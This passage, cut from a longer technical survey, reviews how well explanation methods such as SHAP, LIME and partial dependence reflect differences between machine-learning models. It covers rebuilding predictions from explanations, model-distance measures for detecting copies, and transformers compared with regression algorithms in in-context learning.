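| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
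| Shifting a feature with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Shifts in the prediction are proportional to the attributions of the top two features | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

On the housing data, models that shared a top feature nearly always responded to it in the same direction. On the wine data, they responded in different directions about one time in seven. This test is lenient because two predictions can move in the same direction by very different amounts.

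It is also unclear how much the shared explanation contributed to this result. Pairs of models had the same top feature in 88% to 100% of comparisons, so the test excluded few or no pairs. Showing that a shared top feature indicates similar behaviour would require knowing how often models' predictions also move in the same direction when their top features differ. Accurate models trained on the same data probably respond alike to a strong feature in most cases, whichever feature an explainer ranks first.

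**Models with different top features.** When the top features differed, the expected difference in sensitivity was missing in 66% to 76% of cases, roughly the rate chance would produce. The expectation is met only if one comparison holds for each of the two models. If each comparison were a coin toss, at least one would fail 75% of the time. Spieker and colleagues also describe the results as close to their random baseline, and infer that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explainer.

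That inference may be too strong, because exact SHAP values can fail tests like these. In the earlier example $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$, SHAP ranks $x_2$ first at $(1,4)$, yet shifting $x_1$ by a fixed amount moves the prediction three times as far as shifting $x_2$ by the same amount. SHAP measures how much a feature's distance from its average contributes to the prediction, while the test measures how the prediction responds to a further shift. Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the explainer failed.

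The number of independent comparisons is also smaller than the total. The 16 housing models form 120 pairs, which gives 6,000 comparisons over 50 inputs, and SHAP's top features differed in about 600 of them. The paper lists four variants of boosted trees and four random seeds, so the 16 models are probably four designs, each trained four times.

No linear model was accurate enough to enter either set. The study therefore compares black boxes with one another, and its results do not directly show what agreement between a black box and an analytical model would mean.

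### Why LIME gave almost every model the same top feature

Under LIME, the top features differed in only 3% of comparisons on the housing data and fewer than 0.1% on the wine data, compared with 10% and 12% under SHAP. This may be because a single feature dominates each task, or because LIME's default settings for tabular data hide many of the differences between models.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what those settings do. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. To make an altered copy of an input, it picks a bin at random for each feature, independently of the others, and then draws a value from that bin. With $d$ features, a copy that falls outside the input's bin on $k$ of them gets the weight

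$$e^{-k/(1.5\,d)}.$$

A copy that differs on every feature therefore still has a weight of $e^{-2/3}\approx0.51$, about half that of a copy whose features all fall in the same bins. The average copy differs on three quarters of the features, so the supposedly local explanation is fitted mostly to inputs from all over the data range.

If the weights were exactly equal, the coefficient for feature $j$ would be

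$$\beta_j=\tfrac{4}{3}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_j\text{ in the same bin as }x_j\bigr]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)]\Bigr),$$

where $z$ is a random copy. For models without interactions, this holds whatever the weights are. Suppose that a model predicts an average price of \$200,000 over all copies and \$290,000 over copies with income in the top quarter. The coefficient for a high income is then \$120,000. Other accurate models are likely to have similar averages, so LIME will probably rank the same feature first for all of them, even if they treat individual houses differently.

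An interaction can almost disappear from such averages. Take eight independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, and compare

$$f(x)=x_1,\qquad g(x)=x_1+3x_2x_3.$$

When the first three features all equal 1, $f$ predicts 1 and $g$ predicts 4. The SHAP values for $g$ are 1 for $x_1$ and 1.5 each for $x_2$ and $x_3$. With the default settings, LIME gives $x_1$ a coefficient of about 1.8 in both models and gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ coefficients of less than 0.2 each in $g$. An analyst who looks only at LIME's top feature will conclude that the models agree.

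It is safer to infer similar explanations from similar predictions than the reverse. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients are close for two models whose predictions are close everywhere in the range LIME samples. When LIME weights all samples equally and the predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, each coefficient differs by at most $2\varepsilon$, the same bound as for SHAP.

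Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, observed that LIME's explanations can reflect a model's global behavior. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and used LIME to explain three predictions. The forest's decision boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's linear boundaries had similar slopes. The researchers also measured how well LIME matched black boxes in a small sphere around each input, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.67 on a credit dataset and 0.64 on a news dataset. Narrowing LIME's weighting raised these scores only to 0.70 and 0.67, while sampling around the nearest decision boundary raised them to 0.85 and 0.79.

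Consistent with this account, Thackshanaramana found a gap between tree-tree and tree-linear agreement of 0.261 under SHAP but only 0.078 (0.658 versus 0.580) under LIME, which the study tried on five of the 24 datasets. LIME fits a linear model to every black box, so it is not surprising that its explanations of trees look more like those of linear models.

If an explainer returns the same top feature for nearly every accurate model, finding that feature in both a network and a reference model is almost no evidence that the two are alike, because the match would probably have occurred with any other model in the set. Rawal and colleagues hold that explanations should reveal differences between such models, and by that principle this uniformity is a defect. An analyst can check for it by explaining a model known to work differently, such as one trained without the usual top feature. Agreement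 is informative only if it falls noticeably for that model.

LIME's uniform explanations on the housing and wine data may still be partly correct. Its feature rankings matched how strongly each model responded to the features slightly better than SHAP's did, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 versus 0.63 on housing and 0.31 versus 0.29 on wine. SHAP also found the same top feature in about nine out of ten comparisons. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether LIME's result reflects a dominant feature or LIME itself, and warn against reading it as proof that the models work alike.

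### Sample size and type of model

More training data usually brings the explanations of good models closer together. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) chose the three best of 17 kinds of model for each of five classification tasks, trained them on samples that doubled in size from 16 cases, and explained them with SHAP. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied a lot. As the samples grew, the explanations moved towards a consensus, defined as the models' average absolute SHAP values at the largest sample size. The rank correlation between sample size and similarity to the consensus was 0.88 for heart disease, 0.86 for diabetes and 0.77 for COMPAS.

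Part of this trend is built into the measure, because the consensus includes each model's explanation at the largest sample size. Comparing versions of one model trained on different parts of the data avoids this problem. In that comparison, the correlations with sample size were 0.89 for COMPAS, 0.46 for diabetes and 0.41 for heart disease, and only the COMPAS correlation remained significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

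The other two tasks did not follow the trend. On German credit data, none of the models predicted much better than chance, but Poiret and colleagues found that their explanations could be very similar at small sample sizes, before the similarity fell and then rose again. Similar explanations are therefore not a reliable sign that any of the models is accurate. On data about students, explanations were similar from the start. The models compared were a single decision tree and two boosted ensembles, all at least 96% accurate, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between an interpretable model and equally accurate black boxes. However, Poiret and colleagues consider the task too easy to be a proper test.

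*Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks* (Harris and Grzes, 2019) shows how much the result can depend on the explainer. The study compared random forests with small neural networks. It explained the forests by how often a feature appeared on the path to a decision, and the networks with both gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, network | Agreement between explanations |
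|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 91.4% | 85.1% | Some shared top features, little agreement on the rest |
| Abalone | 54.8% | 56.0% | Most feature ranks |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 68.1% | 72.6% | High with gradients, low with relevance propagation |
| White wine | 70.9% | 58.8% | The same two features important |
| Phishing websites | 89.2% | 87.2% | High |

Higher accuracy did not consistently bring closer agreement between the models' explanations. The abalone models were right only about 55% of the time, yet their explanations ranked most features similarly. On the retinopathy data, whether the networks appeared to agree with the forests depended on how the researchers explained the networks.

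On simulated data with random labels, the forest explanations gave some features high importance, while the network explanations spread importance evenly on the smaller datasets. Harris and Grzes suggest that this is because a decision tree always has to split on some feature, even when none is informative. Explanations can therefore differ because of the form of the model rather than anything in the data.

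### Retraining the same network

Networks with the same architecture and training data can also differ, because training involves random choices. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of these choices: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that source, and another 100 varying all three. They did this on three tabular and two image datasets.

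Accuracy on the image datasets hardly changed between runs. Networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, averaged about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points. Yet at least two networks in the Rashomon set predicted different classes for up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy was about 93%, and the share of test images with such disagreement was mostly below 20%.

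These shares can exceed the limit for two networks, which can disagree on at most 28% of images if each is 86% accurate. An image counts if any two of up to 100 networks disagree on it, so adding networks can raise the share but never lower it. The share is therefore a poor measure of how similar a typical pair of networks is.

Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class. They used four attribution methods and measured the overlap between the most important 5% to 25% of features. On the tabular data, explanation similarity and prediction similarity tended to rise and fall together. Networks with different initial weights generally had the least overlap and also disagreed more in their predictions, while networks that differed only in the order of the training examples or in the dropout were generally more alike in both.

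The size of a Rashomon set was a poor indicator of how similar its networks were. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights often produced the smallest sets, because accuracy varied more and fewer networks came close to the best one. But the networks in those sets were the least alike. For images, the source of randomness made less difference to the explanations. This could be due to the data or the architecture, because the study used a different kind of network for images.

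Thackshanaramana also found that explanations vary more between neural networks than between other models of the same kind. SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 between two neural networks, compared with 0.72 between two tree models and 0.83 between two linear ones. Correlations between different kinds of model were 0.51 to 0.53, so a network's rankings were only slightly more similar to another network's than to those of a tree or linear model. If a network's explanation matches an analytical model's after one training run, it is worth retraining the network several times to see whether the match persists.

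Thackshanaramana proposes finding predictions whose explanations depend heavily on the choice of model by averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models that predict the same label. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four other models 89% of the time when the average over the four was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. One defendant in the COMPAS data had an average of 0.38 over five models. All five predicted a high risk, but XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression to age.

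A high average indicates that another model would probably have a similar explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful. The average can also be low even when the explanations are right because, as DFKI notes, different architectures may learn different but equally valid ways to make the same prediction. In that case, XGBoost could rely on prior convictions and logistic regression on age, and both explanations would be correct.

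## Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations

An explanation that describes how a model uses its features should help predict the model's output for new inputs. The SHAP values for one windy hour add up to the prediction for that hour, but they don't give the prediction for the next one. Selbæk and Hammer combine the explanations of many inputs into a predictor and measure how well it reproduces the black box's predictions on data the explanations didn't cover. Other researchers have run similar tests with people, who study explanations and then guess the model's outputs. Replacing people with a formula removes the variation between them, but it doesn't test whether anyone would understand the explanations.

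### From explanations to a predictor

Selbæk and Hammer calculate the explanations on three quarters of the data and draw a curve $c_j$ for each feature, which gives the feature's effect at each of its values. They shift each curve so that it averages zero. To predict the output for a new input, they read each curve at that input's feature value and add the readings to the black box's average prediction:

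$$\hat f(x)=\bar f+\sum_{j=1}^{d}c_j(x_j).$$

The score is the $R^2$ between $\hat f$ and the black box on the remaining quarter of the data.

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) are already curves. ALE measures how the prediction changes across each narrow interval of a feature, using only the cases in that interval, and then adds up the changes. SHAP and LIME return separate numbers for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases into 20 bins by feature value, average the attributions in each bin, and join the averages with straight lines. For LIME, they first multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean.

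Every curve has a weight of 1. A flexible model trained on the curves might score higher, but it could do so by learning interactions that the explanations don't contain. Its score would then overstate how well the explanations reproduce the predictions.

If an additive reference model (a sum of one function per feature) has exactly the same curves and average prediction as the black box, the reference model is the rebuilt predictor, and the score is the $R^2$ between the two models' predictions. With a score of 0.80, the predictions still typically differ by 45% of the standard deviation of the black box's predictions, even though the curves match perfectly.

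### The best additive summary

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the black box's partial-dependence curves is at least as close to the black box, in mean squared difference, as any other additive function. They prove this by splitting the black box into single-feature effects and interactions, though a shorter proof also works.

Partial dependence sets feature $j$ to a value in every case and averages the predictions. If the features are independent, this equals the average prediction among cases that really have that value. Let $r=f-\hat f$ be what the curves miss. For any fixed value of $x_j$, the average of $r$ is zero, because $c_j$ accounts for the effect of $x_j$ and the other curves still average zero. So $r$ is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, and therefore with every additive function $a$. It follows that

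$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-a)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-a)^2\bigr].$$

The last term is never negative, so no choice of $a$ can do better than $\hat f$.

The curves leave out only interactions. Suppose $f=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The partial-dependence curves are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the score is two thirds. The remaining third comes from $x_1x_2$, and no additive explanation could recover it.

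When features are dependent, partial dependence need not equal the average prediction among real cases with the same feature value. For example, the two anemometers' readings have a correlation of 0.99. If $f=x_1x_2$, setting $x_1$ to any value and averaging over $x_2$ gives zero, and the same holds with the features swapped, so both partial-dependence curves are flat and the score is 0. Yet the additive function $\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2$ predicts $f$ with an $R^2$ above 0.999, because it differs from $f$ by only half the squared difference between the readings.

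SHAP does much better in this example. Its marginal value for each gauge is half of $x_1x_2$, apart from a constant. The bins average these values over real hours, when the gauges nearly agree, so each curve is close to half the squared reading. The rebuilt predictor again has an $R^2$ above 0.999. But the curves would mislead an engineer about the effect of changing only one gauge's reading, because the model's prediction then changes linearly.

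The theorem also implies that, with enough data, refitting the curves' weights can't help when the features are independent. An improvement on held-out data is therefore a sign that the features are dependent, provided the curves are otherwise well estimated. In synthetic data with independent features, refitting changed the partial-dependence score by at most 0.4% for three kinds of model and slightly lowered it for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85, it raised the score by 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, but by only 7% for boosted trees and 4% for random forests. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that trees return familiar values for unrealistic combinations of features while smooth models extrapolate, though they haven't tested this.

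### Results on real data

The study uses nine synthetic designs and 13 public datasets, which have 270 to 8,192 rows and cover subjects such as concrete strength, wine quality and spam. Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on each design and dataset, using 20 random splits of the data.

To check that the score depends on the content of an explanation, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. The table gives the average $R^2$ against the black box on the real datasets.

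| Explanation | Intact curves | Shuffled curves | Intact curves, weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The shuffled explanations scored below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. Adding random noise to the curves lowered the scores steadily, and they reached zero when the noise was between one and two times as large as the variation in the curve.

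Some established quality measures failed this kind of check. Selbæk and Hammer used five of them to score intact and damaged explanations, and recorded how often each measure rated the intact one better. Faithfulness correlation, which tests whether attributions match the changes in output when groups of features are replaced, did so 98% of the time, about as often as the rebuilt predictor (97%). Infidelity, a related test that makes small random changes to the input, rated the intact explanation better than the shuffled one only 35% of the time. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on few features rated the damaged version better in about two thirds of cases.

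SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. It scored lower on all five synthetic designs with independent features, but only by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that feature dependence affects which method scores higher, which fits the theorem and the anemometer example.

Most of SHAP's lead comes from the size of the curves, not their shape. Refitting only rescales each curve, but it shrinks the lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018. LIME gains the most from refitting because its regression shrinks the coefficients.

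Selbæk and Hammer estimate that fixing the weights at 1 lowers $R^2$ by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tabular data. The loss seems larger on their own real datasets, where refitting the weights raised the partial-dependence score from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. They excluded another real dataset because the partial-dependence reconstruction of one support vector machine was so poor that it would have dominated the averages.

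As a further control, they averaged the black box's predictions in each bin, without using attributions, and refitted the weights. This scored 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP and 0.805 for partial dependence. They take this as evidence that the explanations add something beyond the averaged predictions. That seems right, but the contribution is small, and a score near 0.8 is not impressive by itself when a predictor without explanations nearly matches it.

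A high score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. If the model is $g=x_1$ and an explanation wrongly credits the other gauge, the rebuilt predictor is $x_2$, which still has an $R^2$ of 0.98 against the model.

Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors against the actual outcomes and compared them with an additive model of smooth curves fitted directly to those outcomes.

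| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

They see these results as some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models. In their view, a user of a black box with explanations keeps its extra accuracy and loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown. But an additive model's curves describe it completely, while the SHAP curves leave about a fifth of the variance in the black box's predictions unexplained. The unexplained part could determine the outcome of an individual loan application. AUC doesn't measure this loss well, because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases.

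### A circular test

There is a simpler way to predict from SHAP values, which Selbæk and Hammer warn against. For a new input, one could take the training inputs closest to it, add up the SHAP values of each, and average the totals, giving closer inputs more weight. With weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, local accuracy turns this into

$$\phi_0+\sum_i w_i\sum_{j}\phi_j(x^{(i)})=\sum_i w_i\,f(x^{(i)}).$$

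The right-hand side is an average of the black box's own predictions and no longer contains the individual attributions. In the earlier turbine example, replacing the SHAP values of 200, −20 and 10 kilowatts with 0, 0 and 190 would not change the result. A high score would show only that the black box makes similar predictions for similar inputs.

The binned curves avoid this because they keep the features separate. Moving credit from wind speed to turbulence changes both curves, and the new curves usually add up to different predictions. But when two features are strongly correlated, moving credit between them barely changes the total, as in the example where an explanation credits the wrong gauge.

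Interpolating with LIME avoids this circularity because each explanation is a linear model that can make a prediction for the new input. Averaging the predictions of nearby LIME models gave an $R^2$ of 0.463, lower than the 0.540 from LIME's curves.

### Predicting from the top-ranked features

AXE, the reference-free test that Rawal and colleagues propose, has three steps for each input:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
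2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are closest to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the black box's label from the labels it gave to those neighbours.

The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is correct. The top features can differ between inputs, so each input needs its own neighbour search. The published algorithm doesn't remove the input itself from the dataset, so $k$ must be well above 1. With $k=1$, any feature whose values are all different would get a perfect score.

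Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to hide discrimination. These models' predictions depend on race or gender for realistic inputs, but on a harmless "foil" feature for the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME creates, so the explanation names the foil. They built ten such models from data on credit, reoffending and local crime rates. For each model, they checked whether an explanation that names race or gender scores higher than one that names a foil.

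AXE was right for all ten models, scoring explanations that named the protected feature between 0.955 and 1.000 and those that named a foil between 0.680 and 0.765. A measure of how much the output changes when the top features change was wrong for three models, and a similar measure for the unimportant features was wrong for seven. Both of these measures involve running the model on altered inputs, where the manipulated models behave differently.

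This was a fairly easy test for AXE. Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand and gave each a single important feature. On realistic data, the models' decisions depended only on the protected feature, so neighbours with the same race or gender would nearly always have the same label.

AXE gives an explanation the same score for any two models that label the dataset identically, even if they differ on other inputs, because the score depends on the explanation, the dataset and the model's labels for it. Rawal and colleagues intend this, in line with their principle of on-manifold evaluation. This is reasonable for a lender whose future applicants resemble past ones, but it would hide differences in how models respond to an iced-up anemometer if the dataset has no such cases.

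AXE may also fail to identify which of two correlated features a model uses. Suppose a classifier labels an hour "windy" when the first gauge reads above average. An explanation that cites the second gauge instead would score about 0.955 if the readings follow a normal distribution, because the two readings fall on opposite sides of their averages in only 4.5% of hours. If the gauges were perfectly correlated, the two explanations would score the same. Rawal and colleagues write that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but this holds only if no other feature, such as a postcode, predicts the labels equally well.

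High AXE scores also don't show that two models make similar predictions. A classifier and its opposite have the same top features, and AXE can give both a perfect score even though they disagree on every input.

### Distances between models from their LIME explanations

Explanations can also be used to directly measure how far apart two models are. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed such a distance, called Zest, in *A Zest of LIME*. It is meant for detecting stolen models and for checking whether a model has "unlearned" data that its owner had to delete. They argue that comparing weights works only if two networks have the same architecture, and that comparing predictions depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

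Zest explains both models with LIME on the same reference images. LIME masks random patches in copies of each image, so each coefficient measures the effect of one patch. Zest joins each model's coefficients from all the images into one vector, and the distance between the models is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. To detect theft, the owner compares this distance with a threshold, according to *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023).

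Zest still depends partly on inputs, because someone has to choose the reference images. It also measures how the models respond to images with missing patches, which may differ from how they respond to ordinary ones. Like any cosine measure, it doesn't detect differences in scale.

*Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) found that for nine of ten image classifiers, the closest model by Zest distance had the same type of architecture. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) reports that Zest also helps detect servers that secretly train a model on an additional task.

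**Detecting copied models.** *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compared Zest with a much simpler method. The owner collects inputs that the original model misclassifies and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong labels. The table shows the share of copies that each method detected while wrongly flagging at most 5% of unrelated models.

| How the copy was made | Zest | Shared errors |
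|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Further training on the same task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transfer to another dataset | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Removal of some weights | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| New model trained on the original's probabilities | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| New model trained on the original's labels | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| The same, with adversarial training to avoid detection | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Shared errors are informative because accurate models agree on most inputs by being right. Suppose that the original model and a second model are each 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of inputs. A random input has a 15% chance of revealing the difference, while an input that the original misclassifies has at least a 50% chance, according to a bound that Godinot and colleagues prove.

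The new models trained on the original's outputs are the most relevant to whether similar predictions bring similar explanations, because they are trained to imitate its predictions. Zest missed about a quarter of those trained on probabilities and most of those trained on labels. Some of these models may not have imitated the original well, though, since comparing errors also missed many of them. The test probably understates what Zest can do, because it limited each method to 100 queries, while Zest normally uses between 1,000 and 128,000.

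**Models for different tasks.** *ModelGiF* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 networks trained for different visual tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges and classifying scenes. It evaluated several model distances by their rank correlation with how well a network trained for one task could be adapted to another.

| Distance based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LIME explanations (Zest) | 0.359 |
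| Gradient, DeepLIFT or relevance-propagation attributions | 0.619 to 0.685 |
| The networks' internal representations | 0.777 |
| Gradients accumulated along lines between images (ModelGiF) | 0.830 to 0.835 |

The gradient-based methods did much better than Zest, so Zest's low score doesn't mean that explanations are generally a poor basis for model distances. ModelGiF, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the line from a blank image to each reference image and compares the running totals along the way. But Song and colleagues developed ModelGiF themselves, and their test is quite different from what Zest was designed for. The test also measures how useful one network is for another's task, not whether they make similar predictions. A depth map and a scene label can't be compared directly, so two of these networks could be close by this measure without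 having any predictions in common.

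## Transformers compared with known regression algorithms

Transformers trained to do linear regression are much easier to compare than networks for different visual tasks, because textbook algorithms such as least squares solve the same task. Researchers can therefore measure the similarity of both predictions and explanations on the same models.

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It processes a sequence of items, and its attention layers combine information from different items. In these experiments, the sequence is a prompt that contains example pairs and one further input, the query:

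$$x_1,\,y_1,\,x_2,\,y_2,\,\dots,\,x_n,\,y_n,\,x_{\text{query}}.$$

For every prompt, the researchers draw a new weight vector $w$ at random and compute each output as $y_i=w^\top x_i$. They train the transformer to predict the query's output. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it can learn about a new $w$ only from the examples in the prompt, a process called in-context learning.

If the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ holds their outputs, the textbook solution is

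$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is least squares, and with $\lambda>0$ it is ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and takes small steps in the direction that reduces the squared error on the examples fastest. All these algorithms produce a weight vector, which explains how the prediction depends on each feature of the query. For the transformer, the corresponding explanation is the slope of its prediction with respect to the query.

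### Why the two kinds of similarity coincide

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, defined a measure for each kind of similarity. For two predictors $A$ and $B$ that receive the same examples, they are

$$\text{SPD}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A(x)-B(x))^2\bigr],\qquad \text{ILWD}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat w_A-\hat w_B\rVert^2.$$

SPD is the squared prediction difference, and ILWD is the implicit linear weight difference. The researchers find the implied weights $\hat w_A$ by keeping the examples fixed, running $A$ on many queries, and fitting a linear regression to its predictions.

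If both predictors are linear in the query, their weights determine every prediction, and the earlier formula for linear models relates SPD to ILWD. Akyürek and colleagues drew independent features with a variance of 1, so the two measures are equal in this case. The problem in the anemometer example doesn't arise, because no two features are correlated. But because the measures are equal, reporting both adds little evidence.

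If the transformer isn't linear in the query, its prediction is $\hat w_A^\top x+r(x)$, where $r$ is the part that the fitted weights miss. The regression leaves $r$ uncorrelated with every feature, so the difference from a linear algorithm is

$$\text{SPD}=\text{ILWD}+\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x)^2\bigr].$$

Prediction difference is therefore the stricter measure. The extra term matters mostly for prompts with fewer examples than features, where Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformer was not purely linear in the query.

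### The best match depends on noise and model size

The main transformer had 16 layers and learned from prompts with eight features and up to 40 examples. On data without noise, it matched least squares closely. Both measures, scaled for the number of features, were below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The transformer matched ridge regression, nearest-neighbour methods and one step of gradient descent less closely.

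Prompts with fewer than eight examples are the most informative. With eight or more, the examples determine $w$, so every method that fits them exactly gives the same answer. With fewer, infinitely many weight vectors fit, and least squares conventionally uses the shortest. The transformer's predictions were consistent with that choice.

When the researchers added noise to the outputs, ridge regression became the best match. The penalty that matched best was $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true weights. Ridge regression with this penalty is also the most accurate predictor possible on such data. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, in general, the algorithm depends on the distribution on which the transformer learned it.

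This result is less surprising than it looks. The best possible predictor, $B^*$, is the average output given everything in the prompt, and its remaining error is uncorrelated with anything one could calculate from the prompt. For any other predictor $A$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A-y)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(B^*-y)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A-B^*)^2\bigr].$$

The last term is the SPD between $A$ and $B^*$. A transformer that is nearly as accurate as possible must therefore make predictions close to those of this ridge regression, whatever it calculates internally. Accuracy, prediction similarity and explanation similarity coincide here, unlike in the wind turbine study, where the physical model had its own errors.

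Smaller transformers can't reach the best possible accuracy, so accuracy does less to determine which algorithm they match. On noiseless data, a one-layer transformer was closest to a single gradient step, though even this match was poor. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained a second network to recover particular quantities from a transformer's internal activations. The vector $X^\top y$ became recoverable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This is evidence about the internal calculation that predictions alone can't provide, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent and the direct solution both use $X^\top y$ to compute the weights.

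### One attention layer and one gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made a more specific claim about the internal calculation. One step of gradient descent from zero weights, with step size $\eta$, predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}).$$

An attention layer already multiplies items together and adds up the results. Without the softmax, a function that normalises the attention scores, a single layer can calculate this formula exactly, and the paper gives parameters that do so.

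The researchers then trained such a layer from scratch on tasks with ten features and ten examples. They compared it with gradient descent on 10,000 new tasks, measuring the distance between predictions, the distance between slopes, and the cosine similarity between slopes. They chose $\eta$ to make gradient descent as accurate as possible, not to make it resemble the layer. Agreement was excellent on all three measures.

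They acknowledged that the algorithms could still differ and made further checks. The most direct was to compare parameters. After a simple rescaling, the trained parameters nearly equalled the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets had the same error as either. This is much stronger evidence than matching predictions, but the parameters may match only because the task allows so few good solutions. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that one gradient step is an optimal solution for a single layer of this kind.

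Deeper networks of this type were more accurate than the same number of plain gradient steps, and their explanations moved away from those of gradient descent. A variant that the paper calls GD++ matched them better. Before each step, it also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are now the example inputs. This evens out the directions in which the data vary a lot and those in which they vary little, so gradient descent converges faster. For a five-layer network, the match was almost perfect, but it required a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten extra parameters in all. The reference model is then partly fitted to the network, like a surrogate, which makes the match less impressive. Averaging the two sets of parameters also no longer worked without increasing the error.

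### Inputs outside the training range

If two models are linear in the query, multiplying the query by ten multiplies both predictions, and the difference between them, by ten. The relative difference stays the same, so their agreement extends to queries of any size. A standard transformer is not exactly linear, so weights fitted to ordinary queries may not hold for much larger ones.

von Oswald and colleagues tested a broader change, widening the range of all the inputs in a task and not only the query. The single layer continued to perform like gradient descent, but both quickly became inaccurate. The formula for one step shows why. With ten features, ten examples and inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the best single step leaves an average squared error of about half the variance of the outputs. If the range of the inputs doubles, the products $y_ix_i$ become four times as large while $\eta$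 stays the same. The weights overshoot, and the error rises to about five times the variance.

An engineer relying on agreement with the reference would have had no warning of this failure. The match was weaker for deep networks whose layers had different parameters, especially far from the training range. In those tests, the researchers clipped large values to between −10 and 10, which limits how large the errors can get.

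Models that predict alike on ordinary prompts can respond quite differently to deliberately misleading ones. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* cites a 2024 study in which attacks designed for one transformer transferred poorly both to classical regression algorithms and to other transformers that differed only in their random seed.

### Newton's method as a better match

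Fu and colleagues argue that standard transformers resemble a faster algorithm than gradient descent. Newton's method for regression improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S=X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad \hat w_k=M_kX^\top y.$$

Suppose the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, so the correct weight is 2. Gradient descent with a suitable step size gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the error each time. Newton's method, starting from the same value, gives 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Methods like it are called second-order because they use the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

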